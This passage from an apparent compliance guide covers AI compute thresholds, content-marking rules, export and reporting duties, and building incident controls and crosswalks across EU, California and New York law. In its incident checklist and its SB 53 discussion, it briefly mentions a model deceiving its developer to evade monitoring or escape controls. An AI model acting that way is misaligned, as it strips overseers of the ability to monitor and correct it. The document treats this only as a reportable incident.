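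This model's training compute is well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but just under the 10²⁶ in US state laws. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and an estimate 30 percent higher would be almost exactly 10²⁶. Another month of training on the same chips would take the model past 10²⁶.

The total also depends on which computation the developer counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100, but can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. California's frontier law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but doesn't mention generated data. One model can therefore have different totals in the EU and California. A developer that logs chip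 hours by activity, rather than recording only a total, can work out both figures and recalculate them if a regulator changes the method.

### How 10²⁶ outlived its order

Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the figures as technology changed, but Trump revoked the order before the department had done so. By then, Commerce had used the 10²⁶ threshold in an export rule. California's legislature had also put it into SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, along with a test of what the computation cost, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Eight months after Trump revoked the order, California enacted SB 53 with the same threshold in almost the same words, and New York followed in December.

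| Rule | Training compute | Financial test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10²⁶; over 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Act (2024) | Over 10²⁵ | None | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ | Computation worth over $100 million | Vetoed |
| Chip-export rule (January 2025) | Over 10²⁶, for exports of model weights | None | Unenforced since May 2025 |
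| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

A developer that stopped logging its compute when the order was revoked needed the log again within a year. It could discard its records on the rest of the order's definition, such as whether a model had tens of billions of parameters.

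New York's law changed before it took effect. The National Law Review described an earlier version that set a $100 million minimum on the cost of a model's computation and also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a definition with neither feature. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. A procedure built only to price training runs at market rates under the earlier version became obsolete before anyone had to use it.

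Revenue tests don't become outdated as technology changes, but they measure a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. Under California's SB 53, a developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up bought by a large company can take on the full set of duties without any change to its model.

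The compute figures could still change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. In the EU, the Commission first proposed 10²² operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, then raised the figure to 10²³ after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

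### Compute as a measure of danger

The main technical objection to compute thresholds is that algorithms improve quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in about seven months at the fastest. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have doubled in size roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, many of them behind the frontier, while increasingly capable small models stay below it.

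Distillation widens the gap because the Commission's guidelines do not count the computation that trained the larger model toward the smaller model's total. The smaller model can therefore fall below a threshold that the larger one far exceeded. This matters most when a different company does the distilling, because that company may have no frontier duties.

A model can also gain ability after training if it uses more computation on each problem, for example by reasoning at length or trying many answers and keeping the best. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered in one pass would need only 10²⁴ if it worked this way. Ansari's survey of the EU, US and UK regimes found no threshold that counts the computation used to run a model. All these regimes also rely on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level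 Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, accepts most of these objections but still considers compute useful. Developers can measure it fairly authoritatively and estimate it in advance, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. The report concludes that thresholds may work best as a cheap first filter for finding companies that deserve closer scrutiny. Ansari also supports keeping them for this purpose. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities.

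Few people argue for using compute alone, so critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. The harder problem is dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Their number will grow as algorithms improve, and lowering the threshold to catch them will also bring in more harmless models. A threshold can remain a reasonable filter only if officials update it and use something else, such as a test of abilities, to decide what to do about the models above it.

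A developer has less reason than a regulator to rely on a compute filter, because it has access to the model. It can run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on every new model, whatever its size, and use the compute total mainly to work out which filings it must make. Its safety tests can then stay the same if a state changes its threshold.

### Metadata, watermarks and visible notices

Metadata is information stored alongside a file, such as which system made an image and when. The company can add a digital signature, which reveals any later change to the record. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but software can detect. A visible notice is a caption, icon or spoken warning for the audience.

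Text watermarks change how often a model chooses certain words. In a method John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model chooses more often from the favoured part. If the parts are equal, about 100 words in a 200-word passage of ordinary text will come from the favoured parts, give or take seven. If 140 do, the text almost certainly carries the watermark. But if someone replaces half the words, the count falls to about 120 at best. Ordinary text reaches that count by chance about once in 400 cases, which is too often for a service that checks millions of documents.

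### Marking rules in the EU, California and China

The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and Cooley reports that the July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The extension covered only this duty, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that it did not apply to chatbot notices or deepfake labels. A company that believed all the transparency rules had moved to December would have been four months late with those notices and labels.

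The Commission published a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), less than eight weeks before the marking duty began. For most content, the code asks for at least two hidden layers of marking, because no single technique meets the act's requirements that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (DLA Piper, 2026). IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes the two layers as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and says the open C2PA standard is the only existing technology that fits the description of the metadata. Signatories must also offer a free way to check content for their marks, and make their detectors work with one another's by February 2027.

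About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. They can rely on it to show that they comply. Other organizations have to convince the authorities of individual member states that their own methods are adequate.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). LexBlog says California did this to match the EU's date. The rules are also similar. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules said California's law had helped them define and negotiate those rules. Their statement appears in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, whose title gives the date a day early.

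China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued them that March, together with a mandatory national standard that specifies the format of the labels.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Providers of image, video or audio systems with over a million monthly users | Online services that generate content for the public, including text |
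| Hidden mark | Machine-readable; the code asks for signed metadata and a watermark | Provider, system, time and an identifier | Metadata naming the provider, with a content number; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible notice | For deepfakes and some text on public matters, added by whoever deploys the system | Users must have the option to add one | For chatbot text, synthetic voices, faces and realistic scenes, among others |
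| Checking | Free detection, under the code | Free detection tool, required by law | Platforms must check metadata and label what they find |

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the California duties as phased. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to look for the marks and show users what they find.

A company that had prepared for California's original date lost very little when the state postponed the law. The software that signs and watermarks each file, and the tool that detects the signature and watermark, work for both California and the EU. The signing software can also work for China with extra fields. Only the wording and position of the visible notice, the EU's official icons, and the codes that China's standard prescribes are specific to one rule. A developer can keep those in a settings file for each jurisdiction,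 so that a change in the law doesn't affect the software that generates the content.

### How well marks survive

Ordinary handling can accidentally remove metadata. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an OpenAI Sora video with signed metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description, where few people look. California's platform rules address this problem, but a screenshot still doesn't preserve the metadata.

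Watermarks survive ordinary edits better than deliberate attacks. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024) added noise to watermarked images and had an AI model reconstruct them. Against one of the sturdier methods, this removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks, while simpler edits removed no more than 3 percent. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published an attack called UnMarker, which needs no knowledge of the watermark and no access to the detector. After the attack, none of the seven watermarking methods they tested had a detection rate above 43 percent.

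Both teams attacked watermarking methods from published research, so commercial watermarks may do better or worse. The results suggest that a mark is fairly good evidence that content is artificial, but a missing mark proves almost nothing. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often turn off the marking, so those most determined to deceive are the least likely to mark their content.

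A fake nude image of a real person does damage even with a clear label, because the harm doesn't depend on deception. The amendment that delayed the marking duty to 2 December 2026 also banned, from the same date, systems that make such images without consent. To comply, providers need safeguards that stop the system from producing the images, because marking them doesn't satisfy the ban.

### Reports to the Commerce Department

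Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models, mainly on their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how these were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which staff or outsiders try to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

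The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. By September it had answers from major developers and cloud companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, and that month it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would email the department about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the next six months. They would also report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would have 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions. After its last report, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to add.

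The department never finalized the rule, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the order behind the rule four months after the department proposed it.

Companies' answers were confidential, so the public can't see what each company built. But the questions are public, and they show which records a company needed. Most of those records later became useful for other laws.

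| What Commerce asked about | Where a similar duty exists now |
|---|---|
| Training runs planned for the next six months | AI Act: notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold |
| Protection of model weights | California and New York: large developers describe it in a published framework |
| Red-team results and the fixes that followed | California and New York: large developers summarize risk assessments when they release a model |
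| Location and power of large clusters | None of these laws |

The work done only for the filing was fairly small. The department estimated that the new rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies reporting, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. Testing a model and securing its weights take far more work, and both reduce risk whether or not anyone files a report.

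Quarterly reporting has also returned, this time under state law. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York will require the same summary every three months, sent to a new office in its financial regulator. A company that still had its security and testing staff meet each quarter could use those meetings to prepare the summaries, though they cover the risks of existing models rather than the planned training that Commerce asked about.

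The federal government lost more than the companies did, because it no longer had a routine way to learn about large training runs in advance. Testing under Order 14409 is voluntary, so officials are involved only when a developer chooses to take part.

### The withdrawn chip-export rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could get higher limits if they met strict security standards and agreed to detailed reporting. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy no advanced chips. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, but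 exempted weights that anyone could download.

Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it two weeks later. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, cited a former official who thought the administration was divided over how to lead in AI while protecting national security. The planned replacement would have rescinded parts of the 2025 text, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), so in March 2026 the original was unenforced but not fully repealed. Officials can reverse a non-enforcement instruction more easily than a repeal.

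A data-centre operator that wanted a higher cap needed secure buildings and networks, checks on staff and customers, and an accurate record of where its chips were. It still had a legal reason to do much of this work after the January rule was rescinded. The earlier export controls stayed in force (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). On the day it announced the rescission, the department also issued guidance on stopping chips from reaching banned buyers through intermediaries, and a policy statement on the use of chips to train AI models. An operator needs to know its customers and track its chips to follow either document. The reports written only to qualify for a higher cap no longer had a use.

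Developers could also drop any procedure for licensing exports of weights, but they would still need to protect the weights. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and the Commission's guidelines count theft of a model's weights as one. A stolen model is also dangerous whatever the export rules are, because the thief can remove its safeguards.

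Decisions about where to build were harder to undo. To qualify for the broadest permission, a US cloud company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Few companies could have built a data centre in the four months before the rescission, but any that chose a site or signed a lease to fit those percentages had made a commitment that could last for years. A company can limit such losses by negotiating a right to cancel if the rule changes before construction starts.

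## Writing one control to serve many rules

One log of chip hours can serve both the EU's compute rules and California's, and an organization can build its other controls the same way. It lists the duties in every law that applies to it, groups them by the harm they address, and writes one control for each group. It then links each control to the legal provisions in a table, called a crosswalk, and attaches evidence that people use the control.

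### Extracting duties from a legal text

One legal sentence can contain several duties, and the conditions that limit them may be in another paragraph. *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (Breaux and Antón, 2008) presents a method for breaking such sentences into their parts and applies it to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs how US hospitals and health insurers use patients' records.

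The analyst first sorts every statement into definitions, rights, duties and conditions. Definitions show whom the rule covers. The Privacy Rule applies to a "covered entity", a term that includes health plans, which include group health plans, so a group plan has to follow the rules for all three. The analyst then uses the verbs to tell rights from duties. "May" gives permission, "must" creates a duty, and "may not" creates a duty to refrain. For each right or duty, the analyst notes who acts, what they do, with which information, who receives it and why, and writes the paragraph number beside every entry.

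*Towards Regulatory Compliance*, an earlier paper by Breaux, Vail and Antón, gives the example of a patient who asks a hospital to restrict the use of their records. If the hospital agrees, it may not disclose those records unless the patient needs emergency treatment. The paper writes the conditions for this duty as A ∧ ¬B ∧ C, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A means the hospital agreed, B means the patient needs emergency treatment, and C means the patient made the request. A programmer who overlooks B builds a system that keeps an emergency doctor from seeing the records.

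Cross-references make conditions easy to overlook. The four sections covered in that paper contain just under 6,000 words and 98 cross-references, or about one every 60 words. Breaux and Antón recommend reading the whole text once without following any cross-references, then reading it a second time to copy in the missing conditions.

Two people applied the full method to 55 pages of the Privacy Rule. They spent about 26 hours extracting the rules and 29 more working out which rule prevails when two apply. They ended up with 300 rules on access to medical information, with 1,894 conditions and 58 exceptions. They found 90.3 percent of the rules in their first passes, and the other 29 or so only after adding new verbs and phrasings to their list of things to look for. The percentage is measured against their own final list, so it doesn't account for rules they never found. Still, it suggests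 that one careful reading of a law isn't enough.

Careful reading doesn't resolve every ambiguity. One paragraph of the Privacy Rule lists eight types of information that a hospital may disclose, such as name and date of birth, joined by "and". If "and" means all eight together, the software has to handle one case. If the hospital may disclose only the types a request needs, the software has to handle 255 combinations. The engineer should ask a lawyer which reading applies and record the answer next to the paragraph number, because a court or regulator may later decide differently.

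The same method works on Article 33 of the GDPR. A controller must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This rule contains a duty, an event that starts the 72 hours, and an exception. Later paragraphs add a right to send the information in stages and a duty to document every breach, including those the company doesn't report. A company that overlooked the right to report in stages might wait until it had finished investigating and miss the deadline.

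The method works less well on the vaguer duties in AI laws. It can extract who must reduce which risk and by when, but it doesn't define which measures are "appropriate".

### One control for each harm

Companies often sort duties by law, with one folder for the GDPR and another for the AI Act. The same work then appears in several folders, and if a law is repealed, its whole folder looks disposable. Sorting by harm groups duties that the same action would satisfy. The GDPR's security duty and SB 53's requirement that large developers describe how they protect model weights both concern theft by outsiders, so one access control can serve both.

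Reporting duties belong together because they address the same danger: people who could limit the damage don't know about it, or the company repeats the mistake. A control for that group might read:

*Within 24 hours of an alert, the lead on duty establishes who has been or could be hurt, what outsiders have obtained and whether a system has acted beyond its limits, saves the evidence, and names the person who will fix the problem.*

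This wording would make sense even in a country with no AI law. The recipients, forms and legal deadlines go into a separate list, the rule-specific layer.

Evidence consists of the alerts, the time of each decision, the reasons for not reporting, and the repairs that followed. If a company has had no incidents, a rehearsal can supply some of this evidence. For example, staff can stage a false alert on a Saturday night and record how long it takes to reach the lead.

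### What goes into a crosswalk

An auditor learns very little from a crosswalk that only lists a control beside a law, because it doesn't show how much of the provision the control satisfies. NIST's 2024 guidance on mapping one document to another allows five relationships. Two provisions can be equal, the first can contain the second, the second can contain the first, they can overlap, or they can have nothing in common. A company can use simpler labels if it also records which parts of the provision the control doesn't satisfy.

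| Part of the incident control | Provision | Match | What else the provision requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of all data breaches, with their effects and the repairs | GDPR, Article 33(5) | Full | Nothing |
| Copy of the system, saved before anyone repairs it | AI Act, Article 73(6) | Partial | Telling the authority before any investigation that alters the system and could hide the cause |
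| Channel for anonymous warnings from staff | SB 53, whistleblower provisions | Partial | Monthly updates to the person who gave the warning |
| Lead who assesses each alert within 24 hours | SB 53, imminent danger | Partial | Contacting the police or another suitable authority within the same 24 hours |

The last column is the most useful when a rule changes. If California dropped the monthly updates, the company could stop sending them and keep the channel.

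### One process for incidents

All alerts should go to one place, whether they come from monitoring software, employees, customers or outside researchers. The GDPR requires a supplier that processes data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay. The AI Act will require a company that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider of a serious incident. Contracts can name the same address for both kinds of notice.

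The lead then answers factual questions:

- Has anyone died or been injured, or could that happen within hours?
- Has anyone lost, changed or obtained personal data, and where do the people concerned live?
- Has anyone outside the company obtained model weights?
- Outside a test, has a model deceived its developer or escaped its controls?
- Has an essential service, such as electricity or hospital care, stopped working?

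Before anyone repairs the system, staff save the logs, settings and exact model version. They also record when the first alert arrived, when the lead confirmed it, and when the company found a likely cause, because reporting deadlines start at different moments under different laws. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data was compromised. Under the AI Act, providers must report as soon as they establish a reasonable likelihood that their system caused the incident, within outer limits that run from when they became aware of it. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

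The answers lead to the duties in the table, which shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | National data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people | In force since 2018 |
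| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | With the other high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident, including theft of weights | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force |
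| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, in terms close to California's | New office in New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

### When a crosswalk overstates a match

An analyst might mistake "serious incident" and "critical safety incident" for equivalents because they sound alike. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model, along with a file containing the billing details of 4,000 European customers. Copying the file is a personal data breach, so the company has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the company has signed the EU code of practice, it also has five days to report the theft of the weights to the AI Office.

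In California, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. No one has been hurt, so SB 53 doesn't yet require a report. The company should record that reasoning and reopen the question if the thief uses the model to hurt someone. If a crosswalk treated the two terms as equal, the company might send California a report that the law doesn't require. Applying California's definition to the EU would be worse, because staff would wrongly conclude that they needn't tell the AI Office.

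SB 53 also covers incidents that the GDPR does not, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This can happen without anyone being hurt or any personal data leaking, in which case the GDPR's trigger would not catch it. One control can use the same questions, evidence and person in charge for these laws, but it needs a separate trigger for each.

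### When a new law joins

New York's law will add a row to the table in January. The questions and saved evidence can stay the same, but the company will need a new recipient and form. It will also have three days instead of fifteen to decide whether the kind of event California covers has occurred. A company whose lead already assesses every alert within 24 hours won't need to change its schedule, but one that built its process around California's fifteen days will have to speed it up.

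Illinois's law takes effect at the same time and resembles the other two, but someone should still extract the duties from its text and fill in each cell separately instead of copying New York's row.

Other laws require information from a new source. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. None of the lead's questions produces that number, so the company has to make the chatbot count referrals as they happen.

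An amendment may change one cell or several. The EU's proposed changes to the GDPR would extend the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit reports to breaches likely to create a high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces the member states' October position, which also covers incident reporting. The package isn't law yet, so the current deadline and threshold still apply.

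The recipient could also change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarizes a plan for a single entry point, where companies would report an incident once and the system would pass the information to the authorities under each law. It would cover the GDPR and EU laws on cybersecurity and financial firms' IT, among others. White & Case (2026) expects little benefit, because one incident often triggers duties under several EU laws and some would remain outside the entry point. Regulators in different countries could also open parallel cases on the same facts. A company would still need its own table of which reports the entry point had replaced.

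### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

Some companies avoid the detail of each rule by applying the shortest deadline and the widest definition to everything. This makes sense for internal steps, because assessing every alert within 24 hours takes little more effort than assessing some of them that fast, and it limits the damage.

It works badly for reports to authorities. A first report sent within a day often contains mistakes, which lawyers can quote in a later lawsuit. Authorities that receive reports of every trivial event also have less time for the serious ones. Regulators seem to agree. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a blog post by a compliance vendor, reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in their February 2026 opinion. A single form would save companies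 more work than a single deadline, and in June the EDPB put a common template for breach reports out for consultation.

Some duties have no strictest version. The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while the GDPR requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Keeping everything would satisfy the AI Act but violate the GDPR, so the company has to set a retention period for each type of log and record the reason.

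### Keeping the organization's own vocabulary

The control in the earlier example uses the words "hurt" and "obtained", which are not terms from any of the five rules. If it had used "serious incident", staff would have had to learn the AI Act's definition and relearn it after each amendment. The organization's own words can stay the same, and the crosswalk maps them to each rule's terms.

The same applies to the labels on AI systems. When the White House budget office merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into "high-impact" AI in 2025, an agency that had stored only the old labels had to assess each system again, while one that had recorded facts, such as which decision the software informs and whether an official can decide differently, could work out the new label from its records. The facts are also more useful than the label for reducing the risk.

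On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the whole field of AI "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The legal definition did not change, because the order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), defines the new term as whatever the existing statute already counts as artificial intelligence. A simple program that predicts which customers will pay late can therefore be called Super Intelligence in a federal document, although the industry uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

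The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* points out that existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them. The order asked the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition within 60 days, a deadline that passed on 28 November. A new definition would need an act of Congress and could change which systems federal laws cover, but until then the order changes only the terminology.

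The word has already caused some confusion. Giella found the State Department using both terms on one page, and half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their descriptions. The day after the order, California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A supplier to both governments may therefore have to describe the same system in two ways. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the difficulty is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all.

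A company can deal with this by adding a column to the crosswalk for each rule's term and the date someone last checked its definition. It should also update its searches, because a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss new federal notices that say only "Super Intelligence". Replacing the term throughout the company's own policies would create work now, and again if a later president reversed the order.

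### Rules written as software

Some of the crosswalk can go into software that turns the lead's answers into a list of reports and deadlines. For the GDPR, the software lists a report if a personal data breach has occurred, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The software can check deadlines by itself, but a person has to judge how likely the risk is. The software then records that judgment, the reasons for it and who made it.

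Like the label formats for each country, the deadlines and recipients should be settings stored apart from the program. Each setting needs its value, the provision it comes from, the dates it applies and the name of whoever checked it. If the GDPR's deadline becomes 96 hours, an employee adds a second entry with its own start date and leaves the first in place. An auditor reviewing a 2026 incident in 2029 can then see which deadline applied at the time of the incident.

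*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a similar design for banks, with separate software modules for each law and jurisdiction, including the GDPR, the AI Act and US fair-lending law. A bank could replace a module without altering the AI model it checks. The design assumes that rules are easier to separate than they often are. For example, the GDPR and the AI Act both apply to a credit model trained on personal data, so changing one module may mean checking the other.

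Breaux and Antón distinguish compliant systems, which do only what the law allows, from accountable ones, which can also show which rule applied to each action and how the software followed it. A company might report on time every breach the law requires it to report, yet be unable to explain why it didn't report the others because it kept no log of those decisions.

One way to protect the log is to give every record a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's code. If someone deletes or edits an old record, the later codes no longer match. An employee who controls the whole log could still recalculate them all, so it helps to regularly send the latest code to an outside auditor. The codes also can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

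### A setting changed without review

Because settings are easy to change, they are easy to get wrong. An employee who read about the member states' October position and entered 96 hours would have made the company's next breach report up to a day late. An error in a trigger is harder to notice than one in a deadline, because nobody sees the incidents the software fails to flag.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated this problem with a bank's screening software. The software flagged a business if anyone in certain categories, such as politicians, owned at least 25 percent of it. Then the regulator reinterpreted the rule, for example by raising the share to 40 percent, and the software flagged too many cases. A program proposed corrections to the software.

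In one version, the bank accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones, so nearly all the errors they saw were false alarms. The easiest way to reduce those was to stop flagging. Of the 550 changes the bank accepted, 309 made the screening worse. In 49 of 90 runs the software ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged.

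In the other version, every change first had to pass a test on thousands of past cases. To pass, a change had to reduce errors by a statistically significant amount and turn no more than 0.5 percent of the earlier correct answers into wrong ones. Of 7,449 proposals, 144 passed, and none of those increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

The past cases needed new answers first. When they kept the answers from the old interpretation, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. A person therefore has to write down what the new interpretation means before software can test anything against it. If that person misreads the regulator, the software will apply the mistake.

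The experiment used invented cases and a simple search program that could always propose the correct repair. A language model writing free text could fail in more ways. The test was also sometimes too strict, rejecting the correct repair in half the runs after the hardest reinterpretation. The result about visible errors is still persuasive, because many companies review what their software flags far more carefully than what it lets through.

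Before a company changes an incident-reporting trigger, it can test the new setting on the last two years of incidents, including those it didn't report. A lawyer reads any reports the new setting would have dropped. A second person then approves the change, and the log records both names.

### Changes declared in advance

The AI Act contains a version of this idea for the AI systems themselves. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after its release doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider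 planned in that assessment.

Suppose the provider of a hiring tool expects to retrain it every month and to adjust the score an applicant needs for an interview. In its first assessment, the provider states that retraining will use the same types of data, that the required score will stay between 60 and 70, and that it will not release a version in which any group's impact ratio falls below 0.8. The provider can then move the required score from 65 to 68 without a new assessment. Adding an analysis of applicants' voices isn't covered by those statements, so the provider will need a new assessment if that change affects compliance.

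A provider has to show that the system meets the requirements throughout the range it declares, and testing a required score anywhere from 20 to 90 takes more work than testing one between 60 and 70. A narrow range based on the changes the provider made over the past year is probably better than a very wide one.

Akhtyamov argues that a provider can declare both the range and the test each change must pass, and keep the log as evidence. No regulator has reviewed that argument. Article 43(4) also covers only changes to the system, not to the law. If a future harmonised standard required a different measure of bias, the provider would have to revise its declared test.

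### How far automation can go

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) go much further and argue that only software will be able to keep AI systems compliant. They reason that a system may consist of dozens of models from several suppliers and change every week, so a human assessment is out of date soon after it ends. They also cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of a system's total cost.

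Marino and Lane describe two programs. An "Inspector" checks the system against the law, and a "Mechanic" repairs the problems the Inspector finds, for example by removing faulty training data, and then calls the Inspector again. They offer this as a blueprint, with goals for such programs and a way to measure them.

They acknowledge that the Inspector needs complete and current information about everything the law covers, including how the company governs its data and what customers use the system for. If any of it is missing, the Inspector may declare an unlawful system compliant, so the Mechanic won't fix it. Some of the information comes from suppliers the company can't fully trust, and checking it without direct access to their data is an unsolved research problem.

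Running the Inspector more often doesn't solve this. Suppose 20 systems break the law and the Inspector's nightly check catches 18. The other two will probably pass the next night as well, because the Inspector still lacks the same information. After a month, both would have thirty certificates of compliance, which may reassure managers more than a single certificate would.

Marino and Lane also want repaired systems to go back into use without a person testing them, because human testing would delay the correction. In Akhtyamov's simulation, an automatic test was enough to keep out harmful changes, but only after a person had written the new rule and the bank had thousands of past cases with known answers. Few companies have such cases for AI incidents, or for duties as vague as "appropriate" human oversight.

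As Marino and Lane note, the Inspector is useful without the Mechanic. A company can have software check whether a log exists, a deadline is near or an impact ratio has fallen below its limit, and send the results to the person responsible for the control. That person can then spend their time on questions software can't settle, such as whether a breach is likely to hurt anyone.

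## Predicting which parts of a rule will change

A crosswalk records what each rule requires today. If a company could also predict which requirements were likely to change, it would know which to build first. In 2012, Maxwell, Antón and Swire tried to predict such changes from the wording of draft rules, using a method they called the Adaptability Framework (*Managing Changing Compliance Requirements by Predicting Regulatory Evolution*).

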